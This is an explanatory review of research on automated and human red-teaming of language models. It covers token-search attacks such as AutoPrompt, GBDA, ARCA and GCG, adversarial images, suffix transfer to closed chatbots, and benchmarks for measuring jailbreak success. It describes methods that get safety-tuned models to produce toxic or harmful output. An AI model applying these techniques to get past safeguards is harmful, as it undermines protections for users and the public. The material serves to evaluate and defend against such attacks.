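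AutoPrompt adds trigger tokens to each question and changes them one at a time to make the correct answers more probable. It shortlists tokens by their gradient scores, then computes the exact probability of the correct answers with each one. With a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand, the model RoBERTa correctly classified 85.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. The best AutoPrompt prompt, which was mostly gibberish, raised this to 91.4% without changing the model.

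Shin and colleagues describe the result of prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might exist. By the same reasoning, the toxic output that a search finds is a lower bound on what the model can produce.

### GBDA's mixtures of tokens

Guo and colleagues avoided jumps between tokens by letting each position hold a mixture. Their method is called GBDA, for Gradient-based Distributional Attack. It keeps a table Θ with a row for every position and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts each row into weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

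e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j),

where π_ij is the weight of token j at position i. With weights of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the model receives a point between the two embeddings. Weights can change gradually, so the attacker can follow the gradient just as with an image.

The catch is that a mixture may achieve a low loss when none of its tokens would. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by adding random noise to the table before computing the weights:

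π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + n_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + n_iv) / T).

The noise n_ij follows a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight at a position falls on one token, so the search works with inputs that resemble real text. At the end, the program draws actual tokens according to the weights and tests them on the model. Some draws fail even when the loss for the mixtures is low, so the program keeps drawing until one succeeds or it reaches a limit.

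GBDA was very effective against text classifiers. It lowered one news-topic classifier's accuracy from about 95% to 2.5% while keeping the meaning of the articles similar. But that attack succeeded if the classifier chose any of the three wrong topics out of four, whereas an attack that needs an exact three-token output from GPT-2 has to produce one specific sequence out of about 125 trillion.

### ARCA's split objective

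In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), a search method that can change both the prompt and the output. This suits a researcher who wants to find any polite prompt with a toxic continuation.

Let x be the prompt, o the output and f(x) the model's greedy continuation of x. The researcher writes a function φ(x, o) that gives high scores to the behaviour of interest, such as a polite prompt with a toxic output. The task is to make φ(x, o) as high as possible while keeping f(x) = o, so that the model really produces the output. Gradients can't handle this condition directly, because greedy decoding jumps from one token to another. ARCA therefore maximises

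φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where p(o | x) is the probability of the output given the prompt and λ sets how much it counts. If this probability exceeds 0.5, the condition must hold, because each token of the output must then also have a probability above 0.5, and no other token could be more probable at that position. In practice, much lower probabilities were often enough.

ARCA changes one token at a time, like the earlier searches, but changing an output token has two effects. For an output of two tokens,

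log p(o_1, o_2 | x) = log p(o_1 | x) + log p(o_2 | x, o_1).

Changing o_1 affects both the probability that the model produces o_1 and the probability that o_2 follows. The gradient at o_1's embedding reflects only the effect on o_2. No token follows the last one in an output, so this part of the gradient is zero there and doesn't indicate which token the model is likely to produce.

Jones and colleagues therefore split the score of a candidate token v at output position i into two parts:

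- The exact part is λ log p(o_1:i−1, v | x), the log-probability of the output up to and including v. One run of the model gives this value for every token in the vocabulary.
- The approximated part is φ(x, o) + λ log p(o_i+1:n | x, o_1:i−1, v), with v in position i of the output. It covers the researcher's own objective and the tokens after v. ARCA estimates it with gradients.

To estimate the approximated part, earlier methods compute the gradient at the current token, while ARCA averages the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens. This should give a better estimate for candidates far from the current token. ARCA then adds the approximated and exact parts, computes the full objective exactly for the 32 best candidates, and keeps the best one. Prompt tokens have no exact part because the method doesn't optimize the prompt's own probability.

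### Toxic comments as target strings

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA by using each to search for prompts that produce fixed toxic outputs. They took the target strings from CivilComments, a set of nearly two million human-labelled news comments introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The comments date from 2015 to 2017, and up to ten people labelled most of them, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

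Jones and colleagues kept comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic and that had no more than three tokens. This left 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. They tested two models, GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (six billion). For each target comment, every method searched for prompts of two to eight tokens and made five attempts from different random starting points.

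An attempt succeeded if the model's greedy continuation matched the target exactly. The prompt couldn't share tokens with the target or contain close variants of its words, since it is easy to make a model repeat text from its prompt. ARCA and AutoPrompt could make up to 50 passes over all the positions, and neither took more than a minute. GBDA ran 200 optimisation steps on eight prompts at once, to use a comparable amount of computation.

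ARCA had the highest success rate in nearly every condition, and its advantage was largest for long target outputs. However, every method succeeded less than half the time on three-token outputs. GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on these outputs with GPT-2, and it hardly ever found a working prompt for GPT-J.

Some failures may have been unavoidable because no prompt could elicit the target. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a normalised success rate, which excludes targets that no method elicited in any attempt. For three-token outputs from GPT-2, this rate, averaged over prompt lengths, was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

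Suppose one method reaches three of ten targets, and all the methods together reach five. The method's ordinary success rate is 30%, and its normalised rate is 60%. If working prompts exist for eight targets, the method has found 38% of what it could have found. The normalised rate can overstate this share but not understate it, because every target that some method reached has a working prompt. It also depends on which methods are compared, so adding one that reaches targets the others missed would lower the others' normalised rates even if their own results stayed the same.

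Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's higher rate here to the averaged gradients. ARCA's exact term does not explain the difference from AutoPrompt, because the output was fixed and both methods changed only the prompt, where that term plays no role.

Output that matches a target string also isn't always abusive. Two successful prompts were "guinea", which GPT-2 completed with "pig", and "winners and", which it completed with "losers". Raters had labelled "pig" and "losers" toxic because people had posted them as whole comments, probably as insults. Both words were harmless in the model's output. Other successful prompts did lead to obscenities or racist remarks, but the success rate counts all matches equally.

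The methods ranked in the same order on targets unrelated to toxicity. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of US senators, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, AutoPrompt 58% and GBDA at most 5%. The toxic-comment test therefore largely measures how well a method can find prompts that make the model produce a chosen string.

### Toxic output without a fixed target

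In another experiment, Jones and colleagues let the search choose the output, looking for prompts made of harmless tokens that led to toxic continuations. An attempt succeeded if a toxicity classifier gave every prompt token a probability of being toxic below 0.01 and at least one output token a probability above 0.5.

ARCA reliably found such pairs on both GPT-2 and GPT-J at all the lengths tested, but AutoPrompt never did. AutoPrompt failed because it lacked the exact term, so it couldn't account for how well a new output token followed from the text before it. When Jones and colleagues made ARCA begin its prompts with a celebrity's name and favour more natural wording, GPT-2 completed some of them with obscenities or false accusations of serious crimes.

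Jones and colleagues had the classifier score tokens one by one because, when they used a neural toxicity classifier directly in the objective, the search found text that fooled the neural classifier without being toxic. Scoring single tokens is harder to exploit, but it misses toxicity that arises only from a combination of words. A prompt can also be suggestive even if each of its tokens is harmless.

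Some prompts transferred to a much larger model. Jones and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 had completed with two-token toxic comments. GPT-3 began its completion with the same token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and produced toxic text for 20 of them. An attacker without access to a model's weights could therefore search for prompts on a smaller, open model and try them on the larger one.

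### What success on an undefended model shows

GPT-2 readily produces toxic text even without an attack, so eliciting some toxic text from it is weak evidence that an attack works. The results with fixed target strings are more informative, because a model rarely produces a particular three-token comment by chance. They show that gradients can guide a search over tokens towards a specific output, and that ARCA does this better than AutoPrompt or GBDA when all three run for only a short time.

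Successful triggers can also reveal associations a model has learned. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was more strongly tied to contradictions than any other word, so the model had apparently learned to rely on it instead of comparing the sentences. GPT-2's racist trigger is harder to interpret, but the experiments with other group names suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of hostile writing about groups, not just a few phrases about one group.

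An ARCA search that finds no prompt shows much less than one that does, because it may have missed a prompt that works. Jones and colleagues say that proving a model lacks a given failure is one of the problems they leave unsolved.

GPT-2 and GPT-J have no defences, so none of these results measures one. On a safety-tuned model, a search also has to overcome the safety training, often within the limits of a chat format. ARCA's 58% therefore can't be used to predict how ARCA or GBDA will perform on chat models, or by how much GCG, a later attack that uses the same kind of token swap, will outperform them.

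## The same attacks on safety-tuned models

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and GBDA on a safety-tuned chatbot, and both attacks nearly always failed. To find out whether the chatbot was robust or the attacks were weak, they ran the attacks on cases where they knew a working input existed. The attacks failed to find most of those inputs. A stronger search called GCG, introduced a month later, made two safety-tuned models produce most of the harmful target strings.

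### Toxic words in a polite conversation

Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset of example exchanges between a person and an assistant, and cut each off after a random number of rounds. For each conversation, they picked a toxic text of one to three tokens from the set Jones and colleagues had used to test ARCA. The attack had to make the model produce this text in its next message.

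The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the conversation, either before or after the user's question. In the earlier tests on GPT-2, the attacker's tokens came directly before the output. Here, the fixed marker that opens the model's turn always separated these tokens from the output, and so did the question when the tokens came before it.

The attacks aimed for a response that began with the target string, but the researchers also counted responses that contained it anywhere else.

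The paper tested three models. GPT-2 had no training for chat or safety. LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, had no safety training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that other developers fine-tuned into a chatbot, and the paper describes it as tuned to prevent toxic and other harmful output.

| Model | ARCA, tokens after the question | ARCA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
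| GPT-2 | 84% ± 3 | 67% ± 4 | 16% ± 3 | 12% ± 3 |
| LLaMA | 61% ± 6 | 2% ± 1 | 10% ± 1 | 1% ± 1 |
| Vicuna | 8% ± 2 | 6% ± 2 | 1% ± 1 | 0% ± 1 |

The paper attributes the low success rates to the fixed marker after the attacker's tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because ARCA reached 84% on GPT-2, compared with less than half for three-token targets in the original ARCA experiments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the attacker here had 30 tokens instead of at most eight, and the model didn't have to match the target exactly.

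### Was Vicuna robust?

When the attacker's tokens came after the question, ARCA's success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. Taken alone, this difference looks like strong evidence that fine-tuning protected Vicuna.

The other setting doesn't support that reading. With the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded on 2% of LLaMA's cases and 6% of Vicuna's, so the tuned model resisted the attack no better than the untuned one. LLaMA had no safety training, and it produced most of the toxic strings in the first setting, where the attacker's tokens were closer to the output. Its 2% therefore probably reflects how hard it is for ARCA to control a model's output with tokens placed further away. This means that a success rate of 6% or 8% on a tuned model doesn't prove that the tuning worked.

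The models differ in more than safety tuning. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it learned the chat format as well as ChatGPT's refusals. The paper describes LLaMA as trained to chat, but its appendix links to the documentation of the original LLaMA, which Meta released as a text predictor without chat training. A text predictor might be easier to steer with nearby tokens simply because it has not learned to treat a user's message as something to answer.

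It is also not entirely clear which Vicuna the researchers tested. The paper cites the original, but the link in its appendix leads to StableVicuna, a separate chatbot that Stability AI described as trained with human feedback. A better-controlled experiment would compare two copies of one chat model, trained on the same conversations except that only one copy would also see examples of refusals.

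### Outputs that the word check misjudged

Carlini and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that most of those counted as toxic really were. The word check was questionable in fewer than ten cases. Vicuna once swore at the user, as the attack intended, then said it was kidding and was programmed to be polite. In another response, it wrote an abusive message, then noted that such language was inappropriate.

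Whether these are successes depends on the purpose of the test. The attack did make the model produce the target words despite its training, but a user would hardly feel abused by an insult that the chatbot took back in the next sentence. The attacks rely on a toxic opening leading to a toxic response, and these cases show that it doesn't always do so.

These errors all make the attacks look more successful than they were. A stricter judge would have lowered Vicuna's 8%, so the word check can't explain why the attacks failed.

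### The known-solution test

To check whether the attacks had simply missed working inputs, Carlini and colleagues adapted a method that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for testing attacks in general. They built cases that certainly have a solution and checked whether the attacks could find one. The procedure had five steps:

1. They took many short pieces of text from Wikipedia. One such piece might be the name "Barack".
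2. They put different token sequences in front of each piece and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. Where there were too many possible sequences to try them all, they tried a random million.
3. They kept the pieces after which GPT-2 almost always produced the same token but occasionally produced another. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama". If the text before it is "The first name [", however, the model is likely to close the bracket.
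4. They made the rarest of the recorded tokens the target. Brute force had already found at least one input that produced it, so a solution had to exist.
5. They gave ARCA and GBDA the same piece of text and the same target. An attack passed if it found any input that worked, even if it wasn't the one that brute force had found.

The researchers built eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and the length of the target varied. They fixed the probability of the target at one in a million. If this means that one random sequence in a million works, even the two-token cases would have around 2,500 solutions, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

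When the attacks still failed, the researchers let them use more tokens than the cases required. With five times as many tokens, for example, an attack on a ten-token case could use 50.

| Tokens the attack could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

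Brute force scores 100% because the researchers kept only the cases it had solved. It isn't a practical alternative to the other two methods, since it may need a million or more tries for a single rare token. But ARCA missed nearly nine out of ten of these solvable cases, and it still missed more than two thirds with ten times the tokens.

The researchers had to use non-toxic targets in this test, because brute force might not have found a solution for a toxic target chosen in advance either. They also used only GPT-2, since a brute-force search on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than safety-tuned models, so an attack that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on them.

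The test therefore measures how well ARCA and GBDA search. It shows that their failures on Vicuna are poor evidence that no working toxic prompt exists for that model, though it can't show that one does.

### How much a failed attack proves

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how little such a failure proves. Let r be the probability, before the attack, that no working input exists, and let d be the probability that the attack finds a working input if there is one. After a failed attack, the probability that no working input exists is

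r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − d)).

Suppose a researcher is initially undecided (r = 0.5). If the attack finds 11.1% of existing solutions, as ARCA did, a failure raises the probability of robustness from 50% to only 53%. With ARCA's best detection rate, 30.6%, it rises to 59%. Failure of an attack that finds 95% of existing solutions would raise it to 95%.

These figures are only illustrative, because an attack's detection rate on rare tokens from GPT-2 may differ from its rate on insults from a chatbot. If safety-tuned models are harder to search, the true detection rate is lower, and a failed attack is even weaker evidence that the model can't produce the target. The calculation also covers only one target, and a model that can't produce one particular insult may still produce many others.

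### Attacks with images

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. An image encoder turns the image into embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the embeddings of the user's words. The attacker can therefore adjust the pixels gradually instead of jumping from token to token.

As before, the attack aimed to make the model answer a question from Open Assistant with a response that begins with a toxic string from the same set. The search started from an image of random pixels and adjusted it for up to 500 steps. The researchers put practically no limit on how far the image could change, but they measured the change as L2 distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new pixel values.

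| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 (tuned on human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The attack never failed and needed only small changes to the starting image. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the distortions in the table differ by a factor of three to five. Two of the four models are versions of MiniGPT-4, so the results cover three separate designs.

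The images also worked on requests outside the main test. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, MiniGPT-4 wrote a civil complaint about noise if given a random image, and a page of obscene insults if given an adversarial one. With other adversarial images, the models insulted the people in pictures they were asked to describe, and MiniGPT-4 gave advice on getting away with murder, which it had previously refused to do. The researchers considered the advice poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability.

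MiniGPT-4 contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna, and LLaVA contains a fine-tuned one. The right embeddings could therefore still elicit toxic output from Vicuna, so its resistance to ARCA didn't mean that training had removed its ability to produce such output.

However, an image can produce embeddings that no written text would. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on text, so images may have given it inputs that its training never covered. A 100% success rate with images therefore doesn't prove that a prompt of ordinary tokens can elicit toxic output.

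Carlini and colleagues conjectured that such prompts exist. They predicted that a better text search would make safety-tuned models produce harmful output, because image attacks had shown that suitable embeddings exist and the known-solution test had shown that the available searches miss solutions. They also asked that any future attack pass their test before researchers rely on it to measure robustness.

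### GCG

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced a better search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr, two of the paper's six authors, had also worked on the June study.

GCG minimises the loss

L(x) = −log p(target | x),

where x is the whole prompt, including the chat markers, and the target is the text that the response should begin with. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target. If the attacker wants one particular string, that string is the target. If the attacker wants the model to carry out a harmful request, the target is an opening that agrees to help and repeats the request, because a model that has begun its answer this way will usually go on with it.

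Zou and colleagues included the request in the target because a search optimised only for a first word of agreement may find tokens that make the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless.

At each step, the search uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for each position the attacker controls. It then picks 512 single-token replacements at random from the shortlists, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps, so it checked 256,000 candidates for each target.

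GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt. The difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and uses all of a step's checks there, while GCG spreads the same number of checks over all positions. If the chosen position already holds a good token, AutoPrompt makes no progress in that step, but GCG can still improve other positions.

### Harmful strings and harmful requests

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on a new benchmark, AdvBench, which has two parts. The first contains 500 harmful strings, including profanity, threats, discrimination, misinformation and dangerous suggestions. The strings average 16 tokens, much longer than the toxic targets in the June experiments. An attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. The second part contains 500 requests on the same themes, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the request.

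The attacker also had more control over the user message for strings, where its tokens made up the entire message, than for requests, where it could only add a suffix to the request. The next table shows the results for the first 100 items of each part. PEZ is another search that adjusts embeddings and keeps moving them to nearby tokens.

| Method | Vicuna 7B, strings | Vicuna 7B, requests | Llama 2 7B Chat, strings | Llama 2 7B Chat, requests |
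|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

GBDA again failed on almost every target. Testing Llama 2 with only GBDA and PEZ would have suggested that it was perfectly robust to both kinds of target, but GCG succeeded on more than half of each.

This largely confirms the conjecture, though the two experiments differ. Zou and colleagues used no earlier conversation and placed the attacker's tokens at the end of the user's message, which is the easier position. They also left out ARCA, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the June figures comes from the method and how much from a longer search, since the original ARCA runs took at most a minute each. Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that considers all positions at once might beat GCG.

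Even GCG missed working inputs. In another experiment, the researchers searched for one 20-token suffix that would work on many requests. They started with a single request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, up to 25. On Llama 2, the suffix worked on 88% of these 25 requests and on 84% of 100 new ones. Yet when GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on only 56 of 100, although each search could in principle have found the shared suffix. The two experiments didn't use exactly the same requests, but a working suffix probably existed for many of the 44 failures.

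### Why later benchmarks dropped toxic strings

Later benchmarks kept the harmful requests and dropped the fixed strings, partly because their developers were concerned with malicious use. Instructions for a crime could do more damage than toxic text. Carlini and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker gains very little by making a chatbot swear. They called the harms in their own tests fairly benign and the toxic text no worse than what anyone can find on the internet.

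Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compiled 510 harmful behaviours for *HarmBench* in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and misinformation. Abusive language is only part of one category, harassment and bullying. The researchers looked for requests where a model could help more than a search engine. In a small check, one of them searched Google and found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with specific background material.

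HarmBench's rules exclude most of what the earlier toxicity tests counted. Very short instances of a behaviour don't count, so an attack that got only a single swear word from Vicuna would fail. Responses that only discuss the behaviour don't count either.

Another reason was that results weren't comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation methods in earlier papers. Many studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases. The success rate measured this way could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model was allowed to write. The version of this check used with AdvBench agreed with human judgements about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for HarmBench's own classifier. It classified only 28% of random harmless paragraphs correctly, because text can be harmless without containing a refusal.

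Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, went further and asked how useful a response would be to the attacker. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests, and a language model rates each response for refusal, specificity and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but is vague (0.25) and fairly convincing (0.75) scores 0.5. A response that gives no help scores 0, even if it is rude.

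One of their examples shows how this differs from a toxicity test. When asked for help with a forbidden act, a model swore, gloated about breaking the rules and then repeated the request in fragments. Two existing graders, including OpenAI's moderation service, rated the attack a complete success, while the StrongREJECT grader gave the response 0.

### Does success on one predict success on the other?

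In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the string and request tests produced similar rankings. GCG came first and AutoPrompt second on both models, and Vicuna was easier to attack than Llama 2. Either test would have been enough to choose the best search method.

The size of an attack's success rate on strings doesn't carry over to requests. AutoPrompt got Vicuna to output 25% of the strings but to comply with 95% of the requests, so its low score on strings would have badly understated the danger. GCG led AutoPrompt by 63 percentage points on strings but by only four on requests. The two tests also gave the attacker different control over the prompt, so the choice of target can't be the only cause of the gap between their results.

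Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to forbidden requests, produced with 17 attack methods. They then ranked the methods by how well they worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, once using the human ratings and once using each automatic grader. They compared each grader's ranking with the human one by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.10 for OpenAI's moderation service, which looks for harmful content in the text, and −0.39 for a search for refusal phrases. It exceeded 0.8 for both their own grader and HarmBench's. The moderation service covers more than toxicity, but the result suggests that flagged content is a bad guide to whether an attack obtains useful help.

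Requests for abusive text are closer to the old toxicity tests than other harmful requests are. In HarmBench, average attack success was similar across all categories of request, including harassment, but individual models' vulnerability varied substantially between categories. Success at eliciting harassment may therefore be informative about attacks in general but misleading about a particular model's vulnerability to other requests.

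A model's ability also affects the two tests differently. Souly and colleagues found that the attacks which best overcame refusals tended to make the model's answers worse. When they applied the attacks to harmless exam questions, GPT-4o's scores fell most with those same attacks. An attack can therefore break a model's safety training and still get a useless answer. Almost any model can write an insult, so eliciting a toxic string tests the safety training without also testing the model's knowledge. To preserve this advantage, HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the resulting program has errors.

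The better test depends on the question. Toxic strings show how precisely an attacker can control a model's words, and a program can check for them without a judge. They are nearly useless for estimating how much an attack would help a criminal.

### Reusing suffixes on closed models

GCG needs a model's weights, so Zou and colleagues attacked closed models with suffixes they had optimised on Vicuna and the related model Guanaco. They tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8%.

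The differences between these models may have little to do with robustness. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so suffixes that work on Vicuna could be especially effective on OpenAI's models. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by training a model on Claude's answers, finding suffixes that work on it and trying them on Claude. Claude's chat interface also appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model.

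In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suspect that developers had trained the newer models against this kind of adversarial suffix. But the newer models were still easy to attack by other means. When the researchers took the best of their 37 attack methods for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models.

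### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to build on GCG, which *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes as the foundation of many recent attacks that add a suffix to a request. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps the basic search but runs several short searches and selects which of the resulting suffixes to develop further. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) examines whether the attacker's tokens should come before or after the request, a choice that made a large difference to ARCA on LLaMA.

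Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three newer open models, using AdvBench's harmful requests and a set of requests for harmful code. They judged the responses by searching for refusal phrases and, more strictly, by having GPT-4o evaluate them.

| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o as judge | Code requests, GPT-4o as judge |
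|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | not reported | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The stricter judge lowered the success rate by a third for Qwen and about two fifths for Llama. The refusal check didn't work for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, because its reasoning rarely contained the usual refusal phrases.

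The measured benefit of a change to GCG also depended on the judge. Tan and colleagues let the search sometimes accept a slightly worse suffix so that it wouldn't get stuck. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by the refusal check, but the rate didn't clearly change when GPT-4o was the judge.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Three models from three developers can't establish this, since they differ in training as well as size. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no correlation between size and robustness. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that the differences come from training.

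GPT-OSS-20B's 4% is a lower bound on its vulnerability to these requests. To save computation, Tan and colleagues tried 20,000 candidates per search (200 steps of 100 each), less than a tenth as many as Zou and colleagues had used. The search also optimizes for an immediate agreement to help, and a model that reasons first may need a different target.

None of these measurements uses toxic strings or includes a closed model, so they don't show how the best current chatbots would respond to a gradient-based search for prompts that elicit abuse. The companies that hold the weights could run such a search. They could also plant a few rare outputs with known triggers in a copy of the model and report how many the search finds. Outsiders could then consider any low success rate alongside this detection rate.

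## Attack prompts in ordinary language

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish that nobody would type into a chatbot by accident, and finding them requires access to some model's weights. Researchers therefore also search for attack prompts in ordinary language, which resemble what users might type and can be tried by anyone who can send the model a message. A readable prompt can also show what kind of conversation leads to toxic output.

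*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from outside the laboratory. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked this one, the kind of gap that red teaming is meant to find before the public does.

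### People as attackers

For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI Research paid crowdworkers to chat naturally with a chatbot while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. Each conversation was 14 messages long. After every reply, the worker estimated what share of the population would find it unsafe. At least three other people then labelled each message.

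This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those.

The bots gave offensive replies to about a third of the workers' offensive messages and to 12.9% of their harmless ones. But the workers got more offensive replies, despite writing fewer offensive messages, when Xu and colleagues told them to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. These instructions doubled the odds of an unsafe reply as judged by the workers, though they raised the odds by only about a fifth as judged by the independent raters.

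Workers also improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next.

To compare models, Xu and colleagues cut off 180 of the conversations partway through, had each model write the next reply and asked people to judge whether it was safe. BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, replied safely 55% of the time and GPT-2 59.4%. BlenderBot's rate rose to 94.4% when a classifier trained partly on the new conversations checked each exchange and the chatbot changed the subject if the exchange was flagged as unsafe.

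Replaying old conversations gives every model the same test, but the attacker can no longer react to the model's answers. The models that the paper lists as sources of the 180 conversations were all versions of BlenderBot, so GPT-2's slightly better result may only mean that the workers had been trying to provoke a different model.

### Four kinds of model at three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe a larger experiment at Anthropic. In it, 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers didn't know which of four kinds of model they were talking to:

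- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, which taught it the chat format, and no protection against harmful output.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The filtered model wrote 16 responses to each message, and a second model, called a preference model, selected the two least harmful.
- The preference-trained model had learned, through reinforcement learning, to write responses that the preference model scored highly.

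At every turn, a worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the preference model learned to predict these choices. Showing two responses also gave the worker twice as many chances to elicit a harmful one. Most conversations lasted up to four turns. At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded. As a second measure, the researchers took the preference model's worst score for any response in the conversation.

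The filtered models were the hardest to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues note that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers because the same kind of prompt had clearly reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that those fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation.

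The paper's main finding about size is that preference-trained models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend. This difference appears only in the preference model's scores; the workers' ratings of their own success show no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The preference-trained models learned to maximise the same kind of score that the researchers used to measure harm, and each larger model learned from a larger preference model. Part of the trend may therefore reflect better agreement with the scorer rather than greater safety.

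The workers' ratings have weaknesses too. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and their agreement with each other and with the original attacker had a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49.

The large number of attacks also didn't guarantee wide coverage. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them. Some saved time by reusing one sentence that asked for insults, changing only the targeted group and the insults' first letter. Nobody asked for harmful computer programs, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's staff found that asking the preference-trained model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released data contained no attacks of this type. The crowdworkers were also expensive, and the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024)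 puts their cost at $60,000 or more.

### A language model that writes the questions

Perez and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a language model. Their target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot had a written prompt describing how to behave in conversation, but no safety training. The attacker was a second copy of Gopher.

The attacking model generates many questions, the target answers each one, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected. It takes both the question and the answer as input, and it did better than classifiers such as Perspective API that don't use the preceding conversation.

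In the simplest version, the attacking model continued a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone". It wrote half a million different questions, mostly personal ones that people ask to get to know each other. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

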